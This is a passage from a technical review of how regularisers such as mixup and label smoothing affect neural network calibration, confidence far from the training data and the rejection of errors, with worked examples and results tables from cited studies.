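| | Thulasidasan and colleagues | Pinto and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | STL-10 | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 |
| Network | VGG-16 | WideResNet-28-10 and ResNet-50 |
| Mixing strength | a = 0.4 | a = 0.3 |
| Score for mixup | Confidence | Entropy |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Other ImageNet classes, Gaussian noise | The other CIFAR collection, SVHN, Tiny-ImageNet |
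| Change in AUROC from mixup | +2.7 and +22.7 points | −8.5 to +0.3 points |

Mixing strength is unlikely to explain the disagreement, since the two values are so close. The choice of score probably isn't decisive either. Pinto and colleagues used the score that worked best for each method. For most methods this was a score based on the sum of the exponentiated logits, but mixup did worse with it, so they used entropy for mixup. Confidence, entropy and the logit-based score mostly gave similar results in their experiments, though confidence often did slightly worse.

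The kind of unfamiliar input matters more. Thulasidasan and colleagues' big improvement was on Gaussian noise, which Pinto and colleagues did not test. The ordinary VGG-16 was also weakest on noise, at 73%, so there was a lot of room to improve. On photographs of unseen classes, Thulasidasan and colleagues found a gain of 2.7 points for one network, while Pinto and colleagues found losses in eleven of twelve comparisons. Pinto and colleagues' larger body of evidence is the better guide to what mixup does to unseen classes, though the good result on noise may still hold.

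Differences in dataset or architecture could still explain the disagreement. The studies share no training set or network, so comparing them cannot separate these two factors from each other or from the choice of test images. It would help to train VGG-16 on STL-10 and test it on house numbers, or to train a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 and test it on noise.

The two papers also conflict less than their headline claims suggest. Thulasidasan and colleagues showed that mixup lowers confidence on unfamiliar images. Pinto and colleagues agree, but add that it lowers confidence on familiar images as well. This may satisfy a user who only wants a cat-and-dog classifier to give fewer confident answers about bicycles, but not one who needs to separate bicycles from cats and dogs.

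### When mixup worsens calibration

Mixup does not always improve calibration, even on familiar data. In *On Calibration of Mixup Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Maroñas, Ramos and Paredes (2020) trained a range of networks on five image datasets, two of which involve fine distinctions between kinds of bird and models of car. These are their averages over all networks, where ARC is a loss term they introduced.

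| Data | ECE, standard | ECE, mixup | ECE, mixup with ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.4% | 4.4% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 11.6% | 3.7% | 2.4% |
| SVHN | 1.9% | 5.0% | 2.2% |
| Birds | 2.4% | 14.2% | 5.0% |
| Cars | 2.1% | 18.1% | 2.8% |

Mixup improved calibration on CIFAR-100 but worsened it on the other four datasets, drastically on birds and cars. Average accuracy rose on every dataset except cars, where it stayed about the same.

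Maroñas and colleagues argue that mixup imposes a smooth, linear transition between classes regardless of how the classes overlap. Mixup is therefore bound to reduce overconfidence, but the result is calibrated only if the true probabilities also change linearly. They attribute their disagreement with Thulasidasan and colleagues to the much greater depth of their own networks. This explanation is not fully persuasive, because deeper networks tend to be more overconfident, which should leave more for mixup to correct.

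Their table suggests a simpler explanation. Mixup helped on CIFAR-100, the only dataset on which the standard networks were badly calibrated. In the other four cases the ECE was already 3.4% or lower, so a large reduction in confidence would make the networks underconfident. Mixing strength probably also contributed. Maroñas and colleagues took their settings from the original mixup paper where they could. That paper used a = 1 on CIFAR, and Thulasidasan and colleagues also saw calibration deteriorate at that value.

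The ARC term penalises the squared gap between average confidence and accuracy within a batch. Adding it to mixup training removed most of the calibration error that mixup had introduced, while keeping most of the gains in accuracy. This works because the term depends on how often the network is right, whereas blended and smoothed labels do not.

Temperature scaling is another way to correct overshooting, and mixup looks less favourable when scaling is taken into account. Bouniot and colleagues measured the ECE of a 101-layer network before and after scaling.

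| Data | Standard | Standard, scaled | Mixup | Mixup, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.3% | 0.6% | 2.2% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.3% | 1.8% | 5.8% | 2.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 4.0% | 1.6% | 5.5% | 1.9% |

Mixup gave better calibration on two of the three datasets before temperature scaling, but worse calibration on all three afterwards. Temperature scaling uses a single number to correct the overall level of confidence. The remaining error is in how confidence varies from one prediction to the next, and mixup left slightly more of it. Someone who plans to use temperature scaling anyway has little reason to choose mixup for calibration on familiar data, though its accuracy is still a good reason to use it.

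Bouniot and colleagues' own method makes the mixing strength depend on the pair. It draws λ from Beta(τ, τ), where

τ = τ_max · exp(−(d − 1) / (2s²))

and d is the squared distance between the two examples in the network's internal representation, divided by the average over the batch. With their usual settings, τ_max = 1 and s = 0.25, a pair with d = 0.9 gets τ of about 2.2, and a pair with d = 1.1 gets about 0.45. Similar examples mix strongly and dissimilar ones only slightly, which avoids many of the blends whose labels are likely to be wrong. After temperature scaling, the ECE was 0.5%, 1.1% and 1.1% on the three datasets, better than standard training on each.

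The case for mixup is stronger under covariate shift. The next table shows ECE on corrupted images, averaged over all corruption types and severities.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21.8% | 32.0% |
| Mixup | 14.3% | 17.7% |
| RegMixup | 9.9% | 17.0% |
| Distance-dependent mixup | 6.9% | 9.9% |
| Distance-dependent mixup with a clean loss | 5.9% | 6.9% |

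Pinto and colleagues likewise found that mixup halved the calibration error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, from 15.9% to 7.9%, using a version of the ECE in which each group holds the same number of predictions. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the same network's error fell only from 17.4% to 16.5%. A network that is a little underconfident on clean images can lose some accuracy before it becomes overconfident, so part of this benefit may come from the underconfidence that Maroñas and colleagues criticised. But mixup also raised accuracy on the corrupted images, which lower confidence alone wouldn't do.

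### Mixup in distillation

Müller and colleagues found that a network trained with label smoothing is a worse teacher in distillation, where a student network learns from the teacher's probabilities. In *Beyond Dark Knowledge*, Medina, Honeine and colleagues (2026) kept the teacher's training unchanged and used mixup only for the student. They gave each blended input to both networks and trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities.

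The teacher was not trained on blends, and its predictions on them were poor. In a perfectly linear network, the prediction on a blend would equal the weighted average of the predictions on the two originals. The KL divergence between the teacher's prediction and its own weighted average was largest for even blends, where it reached 3.1 to 4.7 depending on the teacher. Although the student learned from these poor predictions, its own predictions on blends were closer to the linear ideal than the teacher's were, for all four teachers.

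These are the results on CIFAR-100, each given first for distillation without mixup and then with it.

| Teacher | Student accuracy | Student ECE |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Large | 82.8% → 86.3% | 4.0% → 2.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.8% → 85.8% | 4.8% → 3.2% |
| ResNet152V2 | 82.0% → 84.1% | 6.1% → 5.0% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 79.6% → 81.1% | 3.1% → 3.6% |

Accuracy rose with every teacher, and calibration improved with all but the weakest. The choice of teacher mattered more on ImageNet, where students of the three stronger teachers had an ECE of about 4%, compared with 12.7% for the baseline student. Mixup does not reliably repair a teacher's bad calibration, since the weakest teacher had an ECE of 15.2% and its student had an ECE of 19.4%, even though the student was more accurate.

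Medina and colleagues also measured accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. In the heaviest fog, the student distilled from ConvNeXt-Large classified 64.9% of images correctly, compared with 46.9% for the baseline student. With Gaussian noise, the gains were smaller and faded as the noise grew. When the images were heavily pixelated, all four distilled students did worse than the baseline. Medina and colleagues suggest that blending two photographs produces smooth changes, much as fog does, whereas pixelation replaces smooth regions with uniform blocks that don't resemble any blend.

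## Why low confidence on the training data does not carry over to distant inputs

None of the five regularisers sets a target far from the training data, so confidence there depends on how the network extrapolates. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) studied ReLU networks, a very common type. They proved that as an input moves farther out in almost any direction, the network becomes almost certain that the input belongs to one of the known classes.

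### The regions of a ReLU network

A unit in a neural network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a constant. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. For any input, each ReLU is therefore either on or off.

Suppose we know which units are on. Those units pass on their weighted sums, and the others contribute nothing. A weighted sum of weighted sums is again a weighted sum, so the logits are an affine function of the input, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant:

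z(x) = Vx + a

The matrix V has one row of slopes for each class, and a has one constant for each class. With N units there are at most 2^N on-off patterns, so the input space divides into finitely many regions, each with its own V and a. Hein and colleagues note that convolutional layers, skip connections, and average or max pooling preserve this structure, so many standard image classifiers have it too.

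In one dimension, the function ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) has three regions. It is zero up to x = 0, rises with slope 1 until x = 1, and falls with slope −1 for all x > 1.

Each region has flat sides and is convex, so the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The ray from the origin through an input x consists of the points αx for growing α. This ray cannot leave a region and later return, because the line between a point before the gap and a point after it would then pass outside the region. The ray therefore visits each region at most once. Since there are finitely many regions, it eventually enters one that it never leaves.

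### The high-confidence theorem

The theorem has one condition, that no region's matrix V has two identical rows. Then for almost every input x there is a class k whose probability satisfies

p_k(αx) → 1 as α → ∞

"Almost every" means that the exceptions take up no volume, like a line in a plane.

To see why, consider the ray's last region and write v_k for the row of V that belongs to class k. The logit gap between classes k and l is

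z_k(αx) − z_l(αx) = α(v_k − v_l)·x + (a_k − a_l)

Let k be the class with the largest value of v_k·x. Its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α, and the constants soon stop mattering. The softmax gives class k the probability

p_k = 1 / (1 + Σ_{l≠k} exp(−(z_k − z_l)))

All the exponentials shrink to zero, so p_k tends to 1, except in directions where two classes tie for the largest slope.

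Identical rows would mean that two classes' logits differ by the same amount throughout a region. Hein and colleagues find this hard to imagine in a normally trained network unless its output is constant. Enforcing identical rows during training would be one way to avoid the theorem's conclusion, but they say that nobody knows how to do it.

The theorem and its proof do not depend on the loss or the training data, so the result applies to any ReLU network that meets the condition, including those trained with input noise, VAT, mixup, label smoothing or an entropy penalty. These methods can change which class has the largest logit in a given direction and how quickly its lead grows. Temperature scaling doesn't help either, because dividing the logits by a constant only slows that growth.

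The argument also holds for a ray that starts at a training image instead of the origin. Thulasidasan and colleagues moved images in random directions and found that the confidence of their mixup-trained VGG-16 declined gradually. But VGG-16 is a ReLU network, so if the theorem's condition holds, its confidence must eventually rise again in almost every direction.

Hein and colleagues' proof concerns the functions a ReLU network can represent. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) instead concerns the functions produced by gradient descent (training in small steps that reduce the loss). It proves that the output of a very wide ReLU network trained this way approaches a linear function as the input moves away from the origin in any direction.

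### A one-dimensional example

In a one-dimensional example, class A has one training point at x = −1, class B has one at x = +1, and the classifier's log-odds for class B are wx. With label smoothing of 0.1, the target probability of the correct class is 0.95, which corresponds to log-odds of ln 19, or about 2.94. Setting w to ln 19 meets this target exactly at both points, so no other classifier can have a lower loss.

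The odds in favour of class B are then 19 to the power x. At x = 1, the training point, they are 19 to 1, which is the intended 95% confidence. At x = 3 they are 6,859 to 1, or 99.985%, and at x = 10 they are about six trillion to 1. The same slope that gives the intended confidence at the training point gives far higher confidence farther out.

Other regularisers change the slope. The table shows the values of w that minimise the loss for several combinations. The input noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, applied to unlimited copies of the data, and the entropy penalty has a weight of 0.1.

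| Training method | Slope w | Confidence at x = 1 | At x = 3 | At x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | 2.94 | 95% | 99.985% | over 99.9999% |
| Label smoothing and entropy penalty | 2.64 | 93% | 99.96% | over 99.9999% |
| Label smoothing and input noise | 1.46 | 81% | 98.7% | over 99.9999% |
| Mixup, a = 1 | 3.5 | 97% | 99.998% | over 99.9999% |

In every row, confidence rises with distance, and a gentler slope only increases the distance at which it approaches 100%. With label smoothing of 0.1, confidence reaches 99.9% at x = 2.3. Smoothing of 0.9, far more than is normally used, lowers confidence at the training points to 55%, but the network still reaches 99.9% at x = 34.

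VAT also changes only w in this model and, as the earlier logistic regression example showed, it can even favour a steep slope.

Mixup does add new inputs. A blend that gives weight λ to the class B point lies at x = 2λ − 1, and its label gives class B probability λ. The target at x = 0.5 is therefore 0.75. Because λ is always between 0 and 1, every blend lies between −1 and +1. The targets follow the line (1 + x)/2, which would give 2 at x = 3. That is not a valid probability, so mixup's linear rule cannot supply a target there.

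A ReLU network is more flexible than this model, and its log-odds could change slope beyond the data. Suppose they rise to 2.94 at x = 1 and then fall at the same rate. This leaves the predictions at the training points unchanged. The network's confidence drops to 50% at x = 2, but then rises to 95% in class A at x = 3 and 99.985% at x = 5. For confidence to stay at 50%, the log-odds would have to level off at exactly zero, which requires the two classes to have identical slopes, and the theorem excludes that case.

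### Radial basis function networks

High confidence far from the data is not inevitable for every classifier. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function (RBF) networks, whose logits depend on the distances to the training inputs x_l:

z_k(x) = Σ_l c_kl exp(−γ|x − x_l|²)

Each training input contributes a bump to the logit of each class. The weight c_kl sets the bump's height, and γ sets how quickly it fades with distance.

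Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training input, K the number of classes, and C the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. Every exponential is at most exp(−γr²), so no logit gap can exceed C·exp(−γr²). Hein and colleagues deduce that every class probability lies within δ of 1/K once

r² ≥ (1/γ) ln(C / ln(1 + Kδ))

The proof uses only the form of the logits, so it holds for any loss and any finite weights.

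In the one-dimensional example with γ = 1, we can choose weights that again give exactly 95% confidence at both training points.

| Position | Logit difference wx | RBF network |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 95% | 95% |
| x = 2 | 99.7% | 75% |
| x = 3 | 99.985% | 51% |
| x = 10 | over 99.9999% | 50% |

Both models have the lowest possible label-smoothing loss, so minimising it does not favour the one that becomes uncertain far from the data. The RBF network is also hard to make overconfident far from the data by increasing its weights. The theorem guarantees that its confidence is within one percentage point of 50% more than 2.4 from the nearest training point. If all the weights were a thousand times larger, that distance would grow only to 3.6.

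Hein and colleagues called it a very important open problem to find a class of neural networks with a similar guarantee.

### Images have a limited range

Because pixel values have a fixed range, the theorem does not directly apply to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge.

In one experiment on ordinarily trained networks, the pixel values of uniform random noise images were multiplied by the smallest factor that gave 99.9% confidence. The values were then clipped back to between 0 and 1, and confidence was measured again. The results table also gives average confidence on ordinary test images and on a separate set of blurred noise images.

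| Training data | Confidence, test images | Confidence, blurred noise | Median factor for 99.9% | Above 95% after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 46.3% | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 98.0% | 72.0% | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 82.5% | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 61.4% | 9.9 | 99.8% |

The scaling factors are modest, and the networks stayed highly confident on almost all the images after clipping. At a factor of 8.1, clipping turns about 88% of the values into 1, which leaves a valid but mostly white image with scattered specks and nothing that resembles a CIFAR-10 class. Even the networks that Hein and colleagues had trained to be uncertain on noise reached 99.9% confidence on inputs multiplied by a large enough factor.

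Another test started from blurred noise and changed each pixel by at most 0.3 to find the image the network classified most confidently. Average confidence on these images rounded to 100% for all four networks. Each used weight decay, a common penalty on large weights that reduces overconfidence.

Some meaningless images within the normal pixel range therefore receive very high confidence. But these images were found by searching for the highest confidence, so they reveal little about how the network treats a typical unfamiliar photograph. On photographs from four other collections, the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was between 74% and 80%, which is lower than the 95% on its own test images but far above the 10% of an even guess. The theorem does not predict these averages, so confidence on ordinary photographs has to be measured.

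### Normalisation and other activation functions

Many modern networks contain layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation. The result always has the same length, however large the activations were. In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) prove that confidence can tend to 1 only if the gaps between logits grow without limit. They conclude that layer normalisation prevents this because it keeps the logits bounded.

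Batch normalisation, which is common in image classifiers, gives no such protection. At test time it rescales each activation by constants computed during training, so a ReLU network with batch normalisation is still piecewise affine.

A network with bounded logits can still give very uneven probabilities. Suppose the last hidden layer has 512 normalised activations, so the activation vector has length √512, or about 22.6. If the weight vectors of two classes differ by a vector of length 0.5, the gap between their logits can reach 11.3, which gives over 99.99% confidence if there are only two classes.

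A tiny network with two hidden activations, x and −x, shows what can happen far from the data. Normalising the activations gives 1 and −1 for every positive x, so the prediction is the same for every positive x. If label smoothing sets the confidence to 95% at a training point x = 1, the confidence is also 95% at x = 10 and at x = 1,000,000. In this network, label smoothing keeps the confidence at distant positive inputs from exceeding 95%, but the confidence doesn't fall with distance from the training data.

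Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, analysed networks trained for regression with squared error, in the limit of infinite width. They averaged the output over the random initial weights. For some training sets, this expected output grows without bound in fully connected ReLU networks without normalisation. A single layer normalisation anywhere in the network keeps it bounded for every training set.

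This guarantee depends on how the network is trained. Ziomek and colleagues also show that some weight settings that minimise the training loss produce arbitrarily large outputs despite layer normalisation. Training from ordinary random weights avoids these settings in the infinite-width limit.

Ziomek and colleagues found that bounding outputs through normalisation helped when they trained networks to predict a structural property of small proteins and tested them on larger ones. The predictions explained 31% of the variance without normalisation and 50% with it. But they stress that stable extrapolation need not be correct, and their networks predicted single numbers, so the experiments do not show whether normalisation makes classifiers appropriately uncertain.

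Replacing the ReLU with a smoother activation function doesn't necessarily help either. Many transformers, the type of network behind most language models, use the GELU, which behaves like a ReLU with a rounded corner. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer on x² between −3 and 3. A single GELU unit grows on one side and flattens on the other, so one might expect the whole network to do the same.

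The outputs of 14 of the 15 GELU networks grew without bound on both sides of the data, because some units grow to the left and others to the right. In one network with 64 units, the slopes far from the data were −5.93 and +5.50. If a classifier's logits grew like this, its confidence would approach 1, much as in a ReLU network. Sigmoid units, which level off on both sides, kept the output bounded, but it levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the training values never exceeded 9.

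### Drift towards a constant prediction

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that as inputs become less familiar, a network's predictions often drift towards a single constant. This constant is close to the best prediction the network could make without using the input, which they call the optimal constant solution.

The constant prediction that minimises cross-entropy gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels. With ten equally common classes, each gets 10%. If a classifier's predictions drifted towards this constant on distant inputs, its confidence there would be low, as desired, even without a regulariser.

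Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets of images and text, with convolutional networks and transformers. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. They then measured the distance between the main network's predictions and the optimal constant. As test sets became easier to distinguish from the training data, the predictions generally moved closer to the constant. Regression networks that predict both a mean and a spread showed the same drift. Their predicted spread grew under shift, which is the behaviour Hafner and colleagues designed the noise contrastive prior to encourage.

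The proposed explanation is that training aligns each layer's weights with a small number of directions that matter for the training data. An unfamiliar input matches these directions less well, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then depends mainly on the constants that each layer adds, which in trained networks add up to a prediction close to the optimal constant. Kang and colleagues measured both the shrinking signal and the effect of the constants in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and saw similar trends with batch normalisation, with layer normalisation and with neither.

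Later work supports parts of this explanation. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with two units in its last hidden layer, so their outputs could be plotted directly. SVHN images of house numbers clustered near the origin, while CIFAR-10 images lay farther out.

*Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) studies neural collapse, the tight clustering of each class late in training. It argues that, with weight decay, inputs from unfamiliar classes end up at the origin in the long run, and that the average output over such a class is uniform. But the average can be uniform even when every individual output is confident. For example, if a cat-or-dog classifier labels half of all bicycles as cats and the other half as dogs, all with full confidence, its average output is uniform.

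The drift and the high-confidence theorem can both hold because they involve different kinds of distance. Kang and colleagues' measure of unfamiliarity reaches its maximum once the simple classifier can separate the two sets perfectly, so it doesn't register any further increase in distance. Their own theory considers ReLU networks for inputs of length at most 1. In the version without added constants, such a network satisfies

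z(αx) = αz(x)

Suppose an unfamiliar input produces a logit gap one tenth as large as a familiar input does. The network is then less confident about the unfamiliar input, as Kang and colleagues found. But if we multiply that input by ten, its gap becomes as large as the familiar input's, and the gap keeps growing as we scale the input further, so the network still becomes highly confident eventually.

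Rocha and colleagues also accept both findings and restrict their claim of unbounded growth to regression networks without normalisation. They point out that a softmax output cannot diverge. Its probabilities are bounded, but growing logits still push one of them towards 1, so the softmax does not explain why predictions would drift towards a constant.

The drift also has exceptions within the normal range of images. When Kang and colleagues altered MNIST digits slightly to fool the network, its predictions moved farther from the constant, although the images had become less familiar. A network that estimates age from photographs of faces drifted towards the constant when they blurred the images. When they added speckled noise, its predictions moved away from the constant, towards higher ages, and they suggest that it may have learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. An unfamiliar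 input can thus contain more of a feature that the network relies on, which strengthens the signal. Kang and colleagues say they do not yet know when one can rely on the drift.

The optimal constant can itself be a confident prediction. If 90% of the scans in a training set are healthy, a network whose output drifts all the way to that constant gives every unfamiliar scan a 90% probability of being healthy. Label smoothing of 0.1 would lower this only to 86%, and mixup would leave it at 90% because blending labels doesn't change their average.

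Kang and colleagues show that a different training target can make the best constant prediction safer. They trained a network to predict the reward for each possible answer to a ten-class problem, with +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. The best constant prediction is then −3.5 for each class and 0 for declining, so declining has the highest predicted reward. As inputs became less familiar, this network declined more often, whereas a standard classifier almost never did.

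### Transformers that read the training data

The networks discussed so far store what they learn from the training data in their weights. TabPFN, a transformer for tabular data, was instead trained in advance on a huge number of artificial datasets. It reads a new problem's labelled examples as part of its input and predicts the labels of new rows without changing its weights.

*What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?* (McCarter, 2025) tests TabPFN on almost the same problem as the worked example above, with one point of each class at −1 and +1. Unlike the logistic model, TabPFN became less certain beyond the two points. McCarter tried to reproduce its predictions with simple formulas, and one based on the distance to each training point matched their general shape reasonably well. TabPFN resembles an RBF network in this respect, although nobody designed its logits to behave this way. The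 behaviour isn't entirely dependable, since the second version of TabPFN produced bumpy curves on the same kind of test.

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, give a partial theory of such models, which they use to detect harmful changes in the data. The theory predicts that when new rows come from a source that barely overlaps with the source of the labelled examples, the model's internal representations of the new rows collapse towards a single direction that does not depend on the row. The model would then give nearly the same prediction for every new row.

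This result concerns extreme shift. Nguyen and colleagues estimated whether their main theorem's condition held on ten benchmarks with more moderate shifts, and it held on none. The interaction between training signals that their proof relies on did change in the predicted direction on nine of the ten. The evidence that their detector is useful at moderate distances is therefore experimental. They describe models of this kind as prone to failing silently when the data change.

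## Why softened labels can hide errors and unfamiliar inputs

Softened labels can also cause problems much closer to the training data. When a network is trained with label smoothing, its confidence scores often rank its predictions less reliably, so a confidence threshold accepts more mistakes and more inputs from unseen classes. This seems odd at first, because label smoothing treats every training example alike.

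### Why the order of confidences should survive

Suppose the most likely class for some input has true probability π. A network that fits smoothed labels perfectly gives this class probability (1 − ε)π + ε/K, where ε is the smoothing strength and K is the number of classes. With ten classes and ε = 0.1, a true probability of 0.95 becomes 0.865, and one of 0.60 becomes 0.55. Smoothing lowers these confidences but keeps inputs in the same order of confidence, and selective classification depends only on that order.

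Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) nevertheless found in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* that smoothing consistently made rejection worse. They point out that the argument above assumes a perfect fit, whereas a real network fits some inputs better than others. It may give 80% confidence to two kinds of photograph but classify one kind correctly 95% of the time and the other only half the time. Smoothing affects these two cases differently.

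### The suppression gradient

With either loss, the derivative with respect to logit z_k is the predicted probability minus the label. For a training example of class y, the two derivatives are as follows (the bracket is again 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise):

cross-entropy: p_k − [k = y]

label smoothing: p_k − (1 − ε)[k = y] − ε/K

Subtracting the first from the second leaves

ε[k = y] − ε/K

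Xia and colleagues call this the suppression gradient. The predicted probability has cancelled, so the extra push from smoothing depends only on the label. At the largest logit, which decides the prediction, it equals ε − ε/K if the prediction is right and −ε/K if it is wrong. If the prediction is wrong with probability P_error, the average is

ε(1 − P_error) − ε/K

Training moves each logit against its gradient, so a positive value lowers the largest logit. The term −ε/K is the same for every logit, so it has no effect on the softmax. The remaining term, ε(1 − P_error), is largest where the prediction is most likely to be right.

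Take the two kinds of photograph with 80% confidence, and again let K be 10 and ε be 0.1. These are the average gradients at the largest logit:

| | Right 95% of the time | Right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.150 | +0.300 |
| Added by smoothing | +0.085 | +0.040 |
| Total | −0.065 | +0.340 |

Cross-entropy raises the confidence of the reliable prediction and lowers that of the unreliable one. Smoothing adds more than twice as much downward pressure to the reliable prediction as to the unreliable one. Their confidences still move apart, but the difference between their gradients shrinks from 0.450 to 0.405. This 10% reduction equals ε, so stronger smoothing weakens the separation more. The reduction seems small compared with the damage in the experiments, though, so the derivation explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

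The same asymmetry is visible in the loss itself. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MaxSup*, show that the smoothed loss is exactly

cross-entropy + ε(z_y − z̄)

where z_y is the logit of the correct class and z̄ is the average logit. The extra term penalises the correct class even when a wrong class has the largest logit. If the network mistakes a cat for a dog, this term lowers the logit for "cat" and slightly raises the one for "dog", which Zhou and colleagues call error amplification. Their own method, MaxSup, replaces z_y with the largest logit, so that the penalty is the same whether the prediction is right or wrong.

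The flaw reduces accuracy only slightly. On ImageNet, a small vision transformer reached 74.4% with one-hot labels, 76.1% with label smoothing and 76.5% with MaxSup. Someone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that label smoothing works well.

### Rejecting mistakes on photographs and sketches

Xia and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on ImageNet, and a third network on Cityscapes, where the task is to label every pixel of a street scene. They varied only the amount of label smoothing, and left out mixup because it also changes the labels.

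When the networks had to classify every input, label smoothing slightly lowered the error rate. As the confidence threshold rose and they classified fewer inputs, the networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy had the lower error rate. The difference was greatest when few errors were allowed. With a 1% error limit on ImageNet, the smoothed networks could classify almost no images. In one street scene, the smoothed and ordinary networks both mistook part of the sidewalk for road, but the smoothed network was extremely confident about those pixels while the ordinary one was quite uncertain.

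Smoothing also harmed rejection on CIFAR-100, film reviews and two tables of customer data, though the effect was weaker on the tables. Xia and colleagues suggest that networks fit such simple data more evenly, which would leave fewer poorly fitted inputs for smoothing to treat differently.

To test inputs that the networks fit less well, they pooled 40,000 ImageNet photographs with about 51,000 images from ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same classes. This is covariate shift, since every drawing has a correct answer. They then accepted the 10% of predictions with the highest confidence. For the convolutional network, the results were:

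| Smoothing ε | Photographs accepted | Error rate | Sketches accepted | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,940 | 1.2% | 1,148 | 6.4% |
| 0.1 | 7,422 | 2.3% | 1,666 | 17.8% |
| 0.2 | 6,808 | 3.3% | 2,280 | 24.1% |
| 0.3 | 6,726 | 3.8% | 2,362 | 27.4% |

Even the usual smoothing of 0.1 raised the number of accepted mistakes from 168 to 470, although it lowered the error rate over the whole pool. The smoothed network accepted more sketches and got a larger share of those wrong. The effect was similar but smaller for the vision transformer, whose error rate on accepted sketches rose from 6.3% to 11.9%.

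Label smoothing can still improve calibration under the same kind of shift. Zhou and colleagues found that it lowered the ECE from 26.0% to 15.8% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Smoothing can bring average confidence closer to accuracy on shifted images while making confidence worse at ranking correct predictions above wrong ones. Someone who uses the probabilities directly might then prefer the smoothed network, but a system that rejects the least confident predictions would do better with the unsmoothed one.

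These results may also explain why several of the most accurate published classifiers are surprisingly poor at rejecting their own mistakes. Xia and colleagues checked the training code of many such models and found label smoothing, which the accompanying papers sometimes didn't mention.

### Dividing the logits by their norm

A simple repair works after training. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, subtract the average logit z̄ from each logit and divide by the p-norm of the result:

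z′_k = (z_k − z̄) / (Σ_j |z_j − z̄|^p)^(1/p)

The largest z′_k then replaces the softmax confidence as the score used to decide which inputs to reject. The predicted class stays the same, so the network keeps any accuracy it gained from smoothing. One chooses p by trying several values on held-out data.

Xia and colleagues found that this greatly improved rejection for smoothed networks, bringing them close to ordinary networks trained with cross-entropy. It made almost no difference to the ordinary networks. To explain both results, they compared predictions with the same softmax confidence. In smoothed networks, the wrong predictions tended to have a higher largest logit than the right ones, as expected from the suppression gradient. In ordinary networks, the largest logit was about the same for right and wrong predictions. The largest logit of a smoothed network therefore contains information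 about errors that the softmax confidence leaves out.

In an invented example with ten classes, two predictions both give the top class a probability of 0.8. In the first, the other nine classes share the remaining 0.2 equally. In the second, one other class has 0.19 and the remaining eight share 0.01 equally. After subtracting the average logit, the largest logit is 3.2 in the first case and 5.3 in the second. With p = 2, the normalised scores are 0.95 and 0.72, so the second prediction now counts as less certain. Label smoothing trains the network to give all wrong classes equal probabilities, as in the first prediction, so a departure from this pattern is a plausible sign of an error or an unfamiliar input.

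Xia and colleagues also prove more generally that, if all logits are positive, adding the same positive number to each leaves the softmax unchanged but lowers the largest normalised logit. The proof does not quite cover the method in use, because subtracting the average would cancel such a shift. In practice, the few largest logits largely determine the score, and subtracting the average does not cancel a shift in those alone. Xia and colleagues confirm by measurement that, at similar confidence, a higher largest logit usually goes with a lower normalised score.

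Normalisation does not fix every case. In another street scene, a large misclassified area kept a high score under both kinds of training, with or without normalisation.

### Smoothing and unseen classes

A network that detects its own mistakes poorly could still detect unseen classes well, so the two abilities need separate tests. In *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks*, Lee and Cheon (2020) trained 40-layer networks on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with different amounts of smoothing. They measured how well confidence separated test images from images in other datasets.

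Label smoothing lowered AUROC at every strength tested, and AUROC fell further as the smoothing strength ε grew. ECE improved at first, so calibration on familiar images got better while detection of unfamiliar ones got worse. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, AUROC dropped most sharply after ε passed the value that gave the best calibration.

Lee and Cheon explain this by comparing label smoothing with outlier exposure, a method that trains a network to give even predictions on a set of known outliers. Write H(a, b) for the cross-entropy −Σ_k a_k log b_k between a target a and a prediction b. Let y be the one-hot label, u the uniform distribution, and w the weight of the outlier term. The two losses are

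outlier exposure: H(y, p_familiar) + w H(u, p_outlier)

label smoothing: (1 − ε) H(y, p_familiar) + ε H(u, p_familiar)

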